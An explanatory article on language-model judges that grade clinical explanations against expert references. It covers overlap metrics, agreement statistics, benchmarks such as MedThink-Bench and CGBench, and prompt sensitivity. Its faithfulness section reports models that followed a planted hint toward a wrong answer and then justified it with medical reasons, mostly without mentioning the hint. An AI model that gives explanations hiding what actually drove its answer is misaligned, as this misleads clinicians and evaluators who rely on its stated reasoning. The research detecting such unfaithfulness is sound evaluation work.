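# Using a language model to grade clinical explanations against expert references

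## What it means to grade a clinical explanation against a reference

Language models, programs that learn to read and write from very large collections of text, now produce diagnoses, summaries and advice in medicine, often with an explanation. Reference-based grading is one way to check these explanations. An expert writes an explanation of a case, called the reference explanation or gold standard, and a model writes its own, called the candidate explanation. Another language model, the judge, then reads both and returns an agreement score, which rates how closely their meanings match. The judge can also be the model that wrote the candidate, but usually it is a different one.

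### Right diagnosis, wrong reason

In an invented case, a nine-year-old girl has lost weight over several months, craves salt and has begun to vomit. Her skin has darkened. Blood tests show low sodium, high potassium, low cortisol and high ACTH, the pituitary hormone that stimulates the adrenal glands to make cortisol. The task is to give the diagnosis and explain the findings.

The expert diagnoses primary adrenal insufficiency. The girl's adrenal glands are failing, so cortisol stays low however much ACTH the pituitary releases, and the excess ACTH darkens her skin. The glands also make too little aldosterone, the hormone that causes the kidneys to keep sodium and shed potassium. She needs hydrocortisone to replace the cortisol and fludrocortisone to replace the aldosterone.

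The model's explanation gives the same diagnosis as the reference and the same interpretation of the cortisol, the ACTH and the skin. But it attributes the high potassium to the lack of cortisol and concludes that hydrocortisone alone will correct it.

That mistake matters for diagnosis and treatment. The review *Pediatric Adrenal Insufficiency* explains that in central adrenal insufficiency, which originates in the pituitary or hypothalamus, cortisol is low but aldosterone is normal, so potassium does not usually rise. Low sodium can occur in both the primary and central diseases, but high potassium helps to tell them apart. A reader who attributed high potassium to low cortisol would expect it in both. According to *Mineralocorticoid effects of fludrocortisone and hydrocortisone in primary adrenal insufficiency*, patients with the primary disease need both drugs, and the model left one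 out.

A grader that marks only the final answer would give the model full marks. Some judges are designed this way, including one in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) whose prompt tells it to compare only the final answers and accept a match whether or not the reasoning is correct. This rule suits questions where people will use only the answer. For clinical explanations, however, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) say in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* that a correct answer with materially invalid reasoning should score poorly on reasoning. They add that the score applies only to the written text, since a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer.

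Flawed reasoning of this kind can be hard to spot. *Mind the Rarities* (2026), a work on rare skin diseases, includes instructions for writing flawed reasoning deliberately. The writer must keep the patient's details, the test results and the final diagnosis, stay within 10% of the original length, and add three or four logical errors that only someone with medical expertise should notice.

### Why counting shared words does not help

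Older automatic measures compare wording. The best known for summaries, ROUGE, counts how many of the reference's words, or short runs of words, appear in the candidate. One variant, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order.

ROUGE-L recall can score a wrong explanation far above a correct one. Suppose the reference is "High potassium results from lack of aldosterone". One model incorrectly writes "High potassium results from lack of cortisol". Six of the reference's seven words appear in the same order, so the recall is 6/7, or 0.86. Another model correctly writes "Without aldosterone the kidneys retain potassium". It shares two words with the reference, but they come in reverse order, so only one counts and the recall is 1/7, or 0.14.

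Both errors occur with real clinical text. In radiology, "blunted costophrenic angle" and "trace pleural effusion" can describe the same finding, and *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) cites the pair as equivalent phrasing that overlap measures penalize heavily. *Automated Pathologic TN Classification Prediction and Rationale Generation*, on lung cancer reports, warns of the reverse error, in which two sentences score high even though they differ in tumor size or stage. Newer measures such as BERTScore compare numerical representations of words in context, so they match some synonyms. But they still give a single similarity score, and *Current and future state of evaluation of large language models* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) argues that automatic measures that predate language-model judges often fail to capture whether a text follows clinical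 logic.

Clinicians can register it, but their time is scarce and expensive. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of language-model judges in healthcare, cites a project in which physicians took about 10 minutes to evaluate one summary of a patient's records and the judge took 22 seconds. In another project, clinicians spent 1,618 hours labeling 13,290 statements from hospital narratives, or more than seven minutes per statement. Croxford and colleagues note the irony that tools meant to relieve clinicians create this new work for them. The case for a judge rests on the time it saves, which does not by itself show that its verdicts are good.

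### What the judge receives and returns

Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, a general survey of the method, describe the judge as a function. In words:

(result, explanation, feedback) = judge(type of evaluation, criteria, item, reference)

The reference is optional, and many judges return only the result. In the girl's case, the item is the model's explanation, the reference is the expert's, and the criteria define what counts as agreement. The prompt normally also includes the clinical question.

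*Verification Mirage* (2026) applies the simplest form of reference grading to questions about medical images. Its judge receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, but not the image. It compares the two answers without attempting its own diagnosis, and returns correct or incorrect. The grading rules accept synonyms and equivalent medical phrasing and allow no partial credit.

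Other judges use a scale. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested one such judge on general question answering. It returns 0 for no alignment, 2 for partial and 4 for exact. The judge runs twice, with the texts in different orders, to guard against position bias (a tendency for the verdict to depend on which text comes first). The final score is the average of the two scores after each is divided by 4, so a 2 in one order and a 4 in the other give (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75.

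The choice of scale affects the grade in the girl's case. The two explanations agree on the diagnosis and most of the findings but disagree on the potassium and the treatment. A judge with a three-level scale can grade this as partial alignment, while a yes-or-no grade depends on the judge's instructions about partial errors.

### Agreement, preference and correctness

People who use language models as judges tend to confuse three questions: whether the candidate explanation agrees with the reference, which of the two is better, and whether the candidate is clinically correct. The answers can differ for the same pair of texts.

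*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives a notation that separates agreement from correctness. Let *A* be the set of all correct responses to a question, *a* the reference and *R* the candidate. *R* is correct if it belongs to *A*, and it agrees with the reference if it is equivalent to *a*. If the reference is correct, a candidate equivalent to it is correct too. The converse does not hold, because *A* may contain many responses that are not equivalent to *a*.

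Another model might argue by exclusion that the fault lies in the adrenal glands, because in central disease the girl's skin would not have darkened and her potassium would probably be normal. This reasoning is sound, but a strict judge could report a mismatch because it never mentions aldosterone. Jiang and colleagues would credit a valid alternative route if it covers the same required decisions or offers a defensible equivalent. A judge could also report a match when the candidate and the reference share an error. If the expert had blamed the potassium on cortisol, the flawed candidate would have agreed with the reference.

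Preference is different because it is relative. If two candidates are both wrong about the potassium because they blame cortisol, one may still be clearer and more complete, and a judge asked to choose will pick it.

The judge can grade pointwise, scoring one text at a time, or pairwise, choosing the better of two texts. Either can be done with or without a reference.

| | With a reference | Without a reference |
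|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | How far does this candidate agree with the expert's explanation? | Is this candidate sound, as far as the judge can tell? |
| Pairwise | Which of two candidates is closer to the expert's explanation? | Which of two explanations is better? |

The agreement score belongs in the top left cell. Grading without a reference spares experts the work of writing one, but the judge must supply the medical knowledge, and it will miss the candidate's error about potassium if it makes the same error. Chandak and colleagues suggest that matching a text to a reference is generally easier than grading it without one, but not always. For example, if a question asks for any network that contains a loop, finding a loop in the answer is easier than deciding whether the answer is the same network as the reference. Clinical questions with many acceptable answers raise a similar difficulty.

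Scores given to texts separately do not convert safely into side-by-side preferences, or the reverse. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* notes that a judge may give one text a 5 and another a 4, then prefer the second when it compares them directly. A forced choice also produces a winner when the texts barely differ, and *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) cautions that such verdicts can overstate the evidence for a difference in quality.

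### Measuring whether the judge is right

Researchers test whether a judge can be trusted by having clinicians grade some of the same explanations and comparing the verdicts. In a hypothetical example, clinicians and a judge each read 100 candidate explanations and decide whether each one agrees with its reference.

| | Clinicians accept | Clinicians reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 76 | 14 | 90 |
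| Judge rejects | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of explanations on which the judge and the clinicians give the same verdict. Here it is (76 + 6) out of 100, or 82%. A judge that accepted every explanation without reading it would score almost as high, at 80%, because the clinicians accepted 80 of the 100.

Cohen's kappa allows for this. It starts from the agreement that would arise by chance if the two sides gave verdicts independently, each at its own overall rate. Both would accept 0.80 × 0.90 = 72% of the time and both would reject 0.20 × 0.10 = 2% of the time, which makes 74%. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that could have been achieved beyond chance:

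kappa = (0.82 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The judge that accepts everything gets exactly 0. On the scale Han and colleagues use, 0.31 counts as "fair", two levels below "substantial".

Sensitivity and specificity show where the errors lie, which kappa does not. To calculate them, we treat the clinicians' verdicts as the truth and look at each column of the table separately. Sensitivity is the share of true matches that the judge accepts, here 76 of 80, or 95%. Specificity is the share of true non-matches that it rejects, here 6 of 20, or 30%, so it accepts the other 14 bad explanations. Specificity is the more relevant measure if the purpose is to catch explanations like the one about the girl's potassium.

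Sensitivity and specificity are also a check on kappa, because kappa's value depends on how common each verdict is. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* and *High Agreement and High Prevalence* both discuss this problem. A much better judge, with sensitivity and specificity both at 95%, has a kappa of 0.90 if half the explanations are true matches. If 95 in 100 are true matches, its kappa falls to about 0.63, although the judge is no worse and raw agreement is still 95%. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* reports the objection that raters may agree on a common verdict because they correctly see that it applies, and that kappa gives them no credit for this. A low kappa is therefore ambiguous when one verdict is much more common than the other. In the table above, the specificity shows that the judge really does miss most of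 the bad explanations.

Clinicians disagree with one another, although the discussion so far has treated them as if they agreed. The fair standard for a judge is therefore the level of agreement among them, called the clinician baseline.

When scores run along a scale, many studies report a correlation instead. Pearson's *r* measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, from −1 to 1. Suppose clinicians give four explanations 1, 2, 3 and 4 points out of 5, and the judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is 1 even though the two never give the same score, while kappa is about −0.23, worse than chance. The formula for *r* subtracts each rater's average before comparing the scores, which removes any constant difference between them. *A Critical Review of Ultra-Short-Term Heart Rate Variability Norms Research* illustrates this with a heart-rate monitor that always reads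 10 beats per minute too high, so its readings are always wrong but correlate perfectly with those of an accurate monitor.

Whether the extra point does harm depends on how the scores are used. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, recommends interpreting correlation and agreement separately, because correlation shows whether the judge preserves the experts' ordering and agreement shows whether it assigns the same labels. A developer who only wants to rank several models can use a judge that scores them all one point too high. But if a hospital releases every explanation that this judge scores 4 or higher, it will release explanations that clinicians would score 3.

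## Choosing the reference explanation and dividing it into steps

An agreement score measures how closely a candidate explanation matches one reference explanation. Its meaning therefore depends on who wrote the reference, why they wrote it, and how the evaluator divides it into points for the judge to check.

### Where references come from

Evaluators can draw on five kinds of reference, which differ mainly in cost and in how much reasoning they contain.

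| Source | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Examination answer keys | Plentiful, with one agreed answer | Often no reasoning, and some keys are wrong |
| Expert curation records | Specialists give reasons for a formal decision | Cover a narrow range of questions |
| Published case reports | Clinicians' own reasoning about real patients | Mostly rare or complex cases, with incomplete reasoning |
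| Purpose-written rationales | Full reasoning, fitted to the question | Expensive, so sets are small |
| Model-written references | Cheap in any quantity | Repeat the model's mistakes |

An answer key usually gives only a letter or a short phrase, but some question banks, including ones in endocrinology, also print an explanation that can serve as the reference. However, keys contain errors. For *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests for language models, a practicing physician reviewed samples from four widely used question sets. The physician found that many questions were malformed or impossible to answer, for example because they referred to a missing photograph, and that some answers were clinically misleading. Medical students who screened questions for *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) removed one about the cranial nerve associated with chewing because the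 marked answer contradicted established medical knowledge.

It is often hard to tell whether an answer key is wrong. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) includes 319 questions from MedQA, a set based on US medical exams, and GPT-4 had failed most of them. Two clinicians answered each question, and on 97 (30%) neither gave the answer in the key. The questions were chosen to be difficult, so this is not an error rate for MedQA as a whole. Either the clinicians or the key may have been wrong. Clinicians familiar with British practice may also have disagreed with a key written for American practice. If so, a sound explanation from one country would fail when graded against a sound reference from another.

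Expert curation records include the experts' reasons, but they cover only the questions that the expert panels take up. One example is the records of ClinGen, a US program whose panels judge which genes and variants cause disease.

Case reports cover more of medicine. *MedCaseReasoning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) started with 98,994 open-access reports and kept the 28,313 that contained the word "differential", which suggests a discussion of rival diagnoses. A language model, o4-mini, then turned each report into a case presentation that ends before the diagnosis, a numbered list of the clinicians' reasons, and the final diagnosis. Each reason had to include a quotation from the report. Further filtering left 14,489 cases, of which 897 form the test set. Four physicians reviewed 100 cases and found 98% free of invented details and the reasoning steps faithful to the report and clinically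 relevant in 93%.

Model-written references need the most checking. MedCalc-Bench tests whether a model can calculate a medical score, such as a patient's risk of bleeding, from clinical notes. Its reference answers were produced by using GPT-4 to extract the facts and scripts to calculate the score. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) audited the 1,047 test answers with a newer model and concluded that at least 27% were probably wrong or impossible to compute from the notes. Physicians then worked out 50 of the most disputed answers themselves, without seeing the original answers or the newer model's. The original answers matched theirs 20% of the time and the newer model's answers 74%. Neither figure describes the whole set, since these were the most disputed cases, but the newer model's answers still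 differed from the physicians' in about a quarter of them. The faulty references also understated the accuracy of leading models by 16 to 23 percentage points.

### MedThink-Bench and the value of a reference

The most detailed test of purpose-written references is MedThink-Bench, which Zhou, Xie and colleagues released in July 2025 with *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They were wary of references produced by language models and gave MedCaseReasoning as an example. The example is only partly fair, because clinicians wrote the reasons in MedCaseReasoning and a language model selected and summarized them.

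Zhou and colleagues built their own set by gathering questions from ten public collections and removing duplicates and questions with images. Medical experts then selected 500 questions that required several steps of reasoning, in ten areas that included pathology, treatment, prognosis and ethics. A team of ten experts wrote the reference reasoning as a list of separate steps. Two of them annotated each question independently, and a third settled any disagreement. Reviewers have found faulty questions in some of the collections, including MedQA, so the quality of a rationale also depends on whether the experts caught any error in the question's answer key.

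Twelve models answered the questions and explained their answers. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, received the question, the whole candidate explanation and the expert's steps, and decided for each step whether the candidate supported it. The score for one explanation is:

score = expert steps that the candidate supports / all expert steps

A model's overall score is the average over the 500 questions. The judge compares each reference step with the whole candidate explanation, so the candidate's reasoning can be in a different order or divided into longer or shorter pieces.

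To find out what the reference contributed, Zhou and colleagues also ran the judge without it. In that version, the judge first estimated how many steps the question required and then counted how many the candidate contained. The table compares both versions with the experts' scores and with older measures of text similarity. Kendall's tau, in the last column, compares two rankings of the models. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

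| Method | Scores of the twelve models | Correlation with experts | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.45 to 0.76 | | |
| Judge with reference | 0.48 to 0.77 | 0.68 to 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Judge without reference | 0.82 to 0.91 | 0.01 to 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Text similarity | Depends on the measure | −0.17 to 0.45 | −0.39 to 0 |

Without a reference, the judge gave nearly every explanation a high score. It gave Med42-70B 0.82, while the experts gave it 0.45, their lowest score for any model. One likely reason is that a judge with no list has to set its own criteria, and a fluent explanation seems to meet them. With the reference, the judge's scores covered almost the same range as the experts' and ranked the models in nearly the same order.

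A reference also helped outside medicine. In *RAVEL* (2026), a study of how well models write and edit text, researchers removed parts of the judge's instructions one at a time and found that the reference mattered most. Without it, when the task was to write a whole text, the judge agreed with human preferences on 56% of pairs, little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Giving a weak judge model a reference does not make its grades reliable. Zhou and colleagues had ten judges grade the same explanations, all written by Llama-3.3-70B. The seven larger judges gave average scores between 0.52 and 0.55. The three smallest gave between 0.70 and 0.89 because they credited many steps that the larger judges marked as missing. The wording of the prompt made much less difference, with five versions producing scores between 0.54 and 0.57. All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the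 exact figures are weak evidence of how current models would grade.

### How much the shared checklist explains

The correlation with experts is hard to interpret because the experts may have used the same list of steps as the judge. Zhou and colleagues describe the experts' scoring in two ways. In one account, the experts decided for themselves how many steps each question required and counted how many the candidate contained. In the other, they checked whether each annotated step was present, which is the judge's task. Both accounts appear in the preprint and in the journal version, published in December 2025.

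Other details favor the second account. The journal version reports how often the judge's individual verdicts matched the experts', which is difficult to calculate unless both assessed the same steps. The preprint's contributions statement also lists the same ten people for annotation and for human evaluation. Even if they counted the steps afresh, some may have remembered the ones they had written.

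Part of the correlation therefore probably comes from the shared checklist, although it is impossible to tell how much from the published figures. The result is good evidence that a model can apply an expert's checklist much as the expert would, but weaker evidence that clinicians who had never seen the list would give similar scores. The reference-free judge was also at a disadvantage in the comparison, because it was not told which steps the experts would look for. A stricter test would use clinicians who had no part in writing the references.

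The individual verdicts also contain more errors than the correlation suggests. On average, the experts agreed with 85% of the steps that the judge credited, and the judge found 84% of the steps that the experts credited. For MedGemma-27B, the highest-scoring model, these figures were 90% and 92%. The experts found about 76 of every 100 steps in its explanations. By a rough calculation, the judge credited about 70 of those, plus about 8 of the 24 steps that the experts found missing, or a third of them. In one published example, the judge credited a line of reasoning that the candidate had raised tentatively and later rejected.

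The journal version, which renames the method from LLM-w-Ref to LLM-w-Rationale, reports that it takes 1.4% of the experts' time, while the preprint's figures imply 8.4%. The difference comes from the choice of judge. Experts needed an average of 3,708 minutes, or about 62 hours, to grade one model's explanations. HuatuoGPT-o1-70B, the judge timed in the preprint, took 311 minutes, while GPT-4o-mini took 52 minutes and cost about 80 cents. Neither percentage includes the time experts spent writing the references, and writing them is worthwhile only if they are used to grade many models.

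### What a step score counts

MedCaseReasoning uses almost the same formula. Wu and colleagues call the result reasoning recall, the share of the reasons in a case report that also appear in the model's reasoning. In one of their cases, a patient developed psychosis after a liver transplant, and the report gave three reasons for ruling out other causes before the diagnosis of schizophrenia. One model mentioned one of the three and scored 1/3, while another mentioned all three and scored 3/3. The second model also discussed graft rejection and delirium, which were not on the list, but this did not affect its score.

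The case of the girl with adrenal insufficiency shows what follows from this. The expert's explanation can be divided into five steps:

1. Low cortisol with high ACTH means that the adrenal glands are failing.
2. The excess ACTH darkens her skin.
3. Lack of aldosterone explains the low sodium and high potassium.
4. She needs hydrocortisone to replace cortisol.
5. She needs fludrocortisone to replace aldosterone.

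The flawed candidate supports steps 1, 2 and 4, so it scores 3/5, or 0.60. Suppose another candidate contains only the five steps. A third contains all five steps and two false statements, that the girl should eat less salt and that her condition never runs in families. A fourth contains all five steps and two true statements, that her craving for salt fits the loss of sodium and that she will need more hydrocortisone during a serious illness.

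| Candidate | Recall: expert steps supported | Precision: candidate's statements found in the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| Complete | 5/5 = 1.00 | 5/5 = 1.00 |
| Complete, with two false additions | 5/5 = 1.00 | 5/7 = 0.71 |
| Complete, with two true additions | 5/5 = 1.00 | 5/7 = 0.71 |

The candidate with dangerous advice about salt gets full marks for recall. Its precision falls, but by the same amount as that of the candidate with useful additions. Wu and colleagues did not measure precision because a case report may not list every good argument, so an argument missing from the report is not necessarily wrong. Catching false additions requires a separate check of whether each extra statement is true, and the reference may not help with that.

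The instructions to the judge in MedCaseReasoning make recall even more tolerant. In one example, the judge is told to match a fever in the reference with a fever due to a viral infection in the model's reasoning, although the reference does not mention a virus. Models that wrote longer reasoning tended to have higher recall, with a correlation of 0.79. This may be because longer reasoning is more thorough, or just because it mentions more possibilities.

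Within these limits, the judge seems to have applied the instructions well. A physician checked 89 of its verdicts and agreed with 84. However, the physician was checking decisions the judge had already made, which may have encouraged agreement.

How the expert divides the explanation into steps also affects the score. If the expert in the girl's case had combined steps 4 and 5 into "she needs both drugs", the flawed candidate would score 2/4, or 0.50. If the expert had instead split step 1 into three steps, for the low cortisol, the high ACTH and the failing glands, the same candidate would score 5/7, or 0.71. Scores from two sets of references are therefore comparable only if the experts divided their reasoning in similar ways.

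With equal weights, a candidate that leaves out only the explanation of the dark skin scores 0.80, the same as one that leaves out only the fludrocortisone, although the second omission could endanger the girl. An evaluator can give essential steps more weight or make them compulsory, but clinicians have to decide which steps are essential before grading starts.

### Valid alternatives

A single reference records one acceptable line of reasoning, so the model that used an argument by exclusion in the girl's case would get no credit for the step about aldosterone. Wu and colleagues call diagnostic reasoning inherently subjective. They advise reading their score as a measure of how closely an explanation follows the patterns of reasoning seen in case reports, and they advise against treating any one report as an absolute standard.

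*A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) found that grading against a single reference could substantially understate how well models had done. The researchers took 100 questions about patients' records and generated more specific readings of each, for example with a stated time frame, along with an answer to each reading. Four physicians checked which of these answers also correctly answered the original question. The researchers then graded the same responses again, accepting the approved answers as additional references. *MORQA* (2025), a collection of medical questions in English and Chinese, includes more than one expert answer to reduce the same understatement. Additional references help, but they multiply the experts' work and can never cover every sound argument.

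A reference can even make a judge worse. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had judges find errors in summaries of news articles. Access to the article made the errors they flagged more precise, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain because the judge began to flag accurate sentences. On questions with a single answer, a reference helped. Clinical explanations share features of both tasks, since a case usually has one diagnosis but several defensible ways to reach it. The step-by-step method avoids part of the problem because it never has the judge flag additional sentences, but as described above, this means it misses false additions.

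### Errors and outdated advice in the reference

When the reference is wrong, the result depends on whether the judge follows it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing correct reference answers with incorrect ones. They told thirteen judges to grade against whatever reference they received. Half the candidate answers matched that reference and half did not, so guessing would score 50%.

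Many judges failed to follow the altered reference. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o graded correctly 98.5% of the time with the original references and 49.8% with random replacements. Its typical mistake was to reject a candidate that agreed with the altered reference. The problem almost disappeared when the replacement was an answer the judge already treated as correct, which suggests that the judges were relying on their own knowledge. More detailed instructions did not solve the problem. The newer GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. These were general questions with short answers, so the effect may be larger or smaller for clinical explanations.

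If a treatment guideline has changed since the expert wrote the reference, a judge that follows the reference will mark down a candidate that gives the current advice. A judge that relies on its own knowledge may accept that candidate, but its score then no longer measures agreement with the expert, and its knowledge may be out of date on other questions. Ye and colleagues therefore recommend updating references continually. Their audit offers a practical way to do this, in which a model works out each answer independently and physicians review the cases where it differs most from the reference.

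### Whether the stated reasoning produced the answer

A candidate explanation can match every step of a sound reference and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, March 2026) tested the faithfulness of ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions.

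In the first experiment, each model gave an answer and up to five reasons, and quoted the part of the question that each reason relied on. The researchers blacked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues take this to suggest that many of the stated reasons did not drive the answers. But an examination question often contains several clues to the same diagnosis, so a model may have used a clue and still give the same answer without it. In the example they print, the deletion removes the words "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still says that the boy has been hospitalized several times for bacterial infections. The authors accept that removing one passage at a time gives only a lower bound on the influence of the reasons.

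The study's experiment with hints is more convincing. The researchers added a line to the question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it in about half of the cases. The hint was blunt, and models trained to follow instructions may treat such a line as an instruction, so the experiment does not show how often subtler cues have the same effect. It does show that a model can take its answer from a hint but justify it with medical reasons. A judge that receives only the explanation and the reference cannot detect this. To detect it, researchers have to change the question and see whether the answer and the explanation change together.

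## Asking the judge whether two explanations agree

The judge can answer a single yes-or-no question about whether two whole explanations agree, instead of the many small questions on a checklist. Queen, Zhang and Zou (2025), in *CGBench*, used this method to compare models' explanations of genetic evidence with those of expert curators. They published the prompts, the sampling settings and the results of a small manual check, so readers can follow the procedure step by step and see where it is weak.

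### The curators' explanations

The reference explanations come from ClinGen's expert panels, which classify variants, or differences in a person's DNA. Most variants are harmless. ClinGen combines clinical, genetic, population and functional evidence with expert review to place each variant in one of five categories, from pathogenic to benign.

Curators label each piece of evidence with a code that records its type, its strength and whether it suggests the variant is benign or pathogenic. The code BS2, for example, marks strong evidence that a variant is benign. It applies when a healthy adult carries the variant, although the disease should have appeared early in life. The curator records the code, cites the paper that supports it and writes a short explanation of why it applies.

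In the explanation part of CGBench, a model receives the variant, the disease, how it is inherited, a scientific paper and the list of codes with their definitions. It returns a code and an explanation. The judge compares this explanation with the expert's only when the model has chosen the right code, so it checks whether a right answer is also based on the right evidence.

### What counts as a match

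Queen and colleagues count two explanations as a match if they refer to the same piece of evidence and draw similar conclusions from it. Suppose a curator applies BS2 to a variant linked to Pompe disease, an inherited enzyme deficiency that weakens the muscles, and explains that a healthy man of 50 carries two copies of the variant. Three models also choose BS2.

| Candidate explanation | Match? | Reason |
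|---|---|---|
| An unaffected man of 50 has two copies of the variant, and his enzyme activity is normal | Yes | Same man, same conclusion, more detail |
| Cells with the variant made normal amounts of the enzyme, so the variant is harmless | No | Different experiment |
| The man of 50 is healthy but could still fall ill, so his case says little about the variant | No | Same man, different conclusion |

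The prompt instructs the judge to compare content and ignore wording, since one explanation may be much terser than the other. The judge must answer no if the explanations contradict each other, refer to different experiments, or reach different conclusions about the same experiment. Extra detail is acceptable, so a false detail can pass if it does not contradict the curator's explanation. Recall has the same gap in step-by-step grading. A sound explanation fails if it is based on other evidence in the paper. Queen and colleagues accept this and say they measure agreement with the human interpretation, not absolute correctness.

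The definition suits ClinGen because each record concerns one code and usually one finding, but the girl's case covers several findings. Under the CGBench prompt, the judge should probably answer no to the flawed candidate because it contradicts the expert about the potassium. A candidate that got everything wrong would also get a no. An evaluator with longer explanations has to either ask about each finding separately or state how serious a disagreement must be before the answer is no.

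The prompt tells the judge to think step by step, but the required format puts the decision on the first line and the explanation after it. A language model produces text in order, so an explanation written after the decision cannot influence it. Unless the judge reasons before starting its formatted answer, the explanation only justifies a decision already made. Putting the explanation first would fix this.

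### How much the wording matters

Terms such as "similar conclusions" are open to interpretation, and another evaluator might phrase the question differently. Two studies from 2026 measured how often a judge's verdict changes when only the phrasing changes, and one found a much larger effect than the other.

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items. Each judge graded each item four times, twice under each of two instructions with different wording, such as whether a statement was factually correct or whether it was accurate. The repeats matter because a judge sometimes changes its verdict even when the prompt is identical. If a judge gives the same verdict on 97 of 100 exact repeats and on 92 of 100 reworded ones, the wording accounts for only 5 of the 8 points of disagreement on the reworded items.

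Rewording reduced agreement on all four of the researchers' tasks, and on two of them the loss passed the threshold they had set for practical importance. The largest loss, about three times the next largest, came when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. Coherence remained the least stable task even after the researchers reduced its ratings to two categories, so the vagueness of the criterion may matter more than the number of possible scores.

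Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found much larger effects with five wordings of each prompt. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters. Agreement was 0.89 when they repeated an identical prompt. Across the five wordings it averaged 0.40 in their main table, although their text also gives 0.24. In the task closest to comparing explanations, judges rated how much the content of a text overlapped with a reference. Agreement across wordings on that task averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.23 to 0.54 depending on the model.

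Some of these rewordings may have changed the question. One prompt asks whether a response is understandable, while its variant asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend", which is a stricter standard. Annotators who compared pairs of prompts rated their equivalence at only 76 out of 100 on average. But changes in meaning cannot be the whole explanation, because human annotators given the same reworded instructions still reached a kappa of 0.80.

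The three prompts in CGBench use the same question but include different information, so the results do not show how much rephrasing the question would change the scores. Even if another phrasing gave a similar total, individual verdicts could still change. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) varied the instructions for a judge that chooses the better of two answers. Putting accuracy first in the criteria changed the outcome on 6.7 percentage points more items than rerunning the same instructions did, yet the total score barely moved. A version that asked for a verdict without reasoning, and dropped several other instructions, changed 28.2 points more outcomes and lowered the total by about 4 points. Changes that cancel out are tolerable for estimating an overall agreement rate, but not for deciding which explanations a clinician should read.

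Evaluators sometimes add worked examples to the judge's prompt to clarify the criteria, though the CGBench judge has none. These examples can bias the judge. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the share of examples with the verdict "yes" and compared the judge with human consensus on two sets of 200 answers. When most examples were acceptances, the judge accepted 86% of one set and 83% of the other, 29.5 and 19.5 percentage points more than the humans did. When most were rejections, its acceptance rate stayed within 1.5 points of theirs. An evaluator who happens to collect mostly good matches as examples could therefore inflate the agreement rate without noticing.

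### The manual check

To choose among their prompts, Queen and colleagues reviewed by hand 40 explanations that GPT-4o and Llama 4 had written, all from cases in which the model had chosen the right code. A medical trainee with experience in clinical genetics research helped with the review. The reviewers scored how well each explanation corresponded to the curator's, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers counted scores of 1 and 2 as non-matches and scores of 4 and 5 as matches, and they left out explanations with a neutral score of 3.

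Neutral cases are explanations on which a careful reader could not decide. Leaving them out makes the judge's task easier than it is in real use, where it still has to answer yes or no on them. If 8 of the 40 explanations were neutral and the judge was right on 24 of the other 32, its accuracy would be 75%, but only on the clearer four fifths of the material.

The check has other limits. It doesn't measure how well two qualified reviewers would agree with each other, so there is no clinician baseline for the judge. It includes no explanations by o4-mini, a third model that the judge later graded. The researchers also used the same 40 explanations to pick the best prompt and to report its performance, which tends to overstate that performance. They acknowledge that more extensive validation is needed to establish whether the judge is trustworthy.

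### How much context to give the judge

The first prompt contained only the two explanations and the definition of a match. The second added the task, the variant, the disease, the pattern of inheritance, and the evidence code with its description. The third added the full text of the paper.

The researchers compared the prompts by their F1 score, which combines sensitivity with precision, the share of accepted explanations that are true matches:

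F1 = 2 × true matches accepted / (2 × true matches accepted + non-matches accepted + true matches rejected)

F1 does not count correct rejections of non-matches. If half the explanations are true matches, a judge that accepts everything has an F1 of 0.67.

| What the judge receives | Sensitivity | Specificity | Published F1 | Matches per non-match implied by the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations only | 1.00 | 0.375 | 0.615 | 0.50 |
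| Explanations and task | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.744 | 0.80 |
| Explanations, task and full paper | 0.85 | 0.375 | 0.723 | 1.25 |

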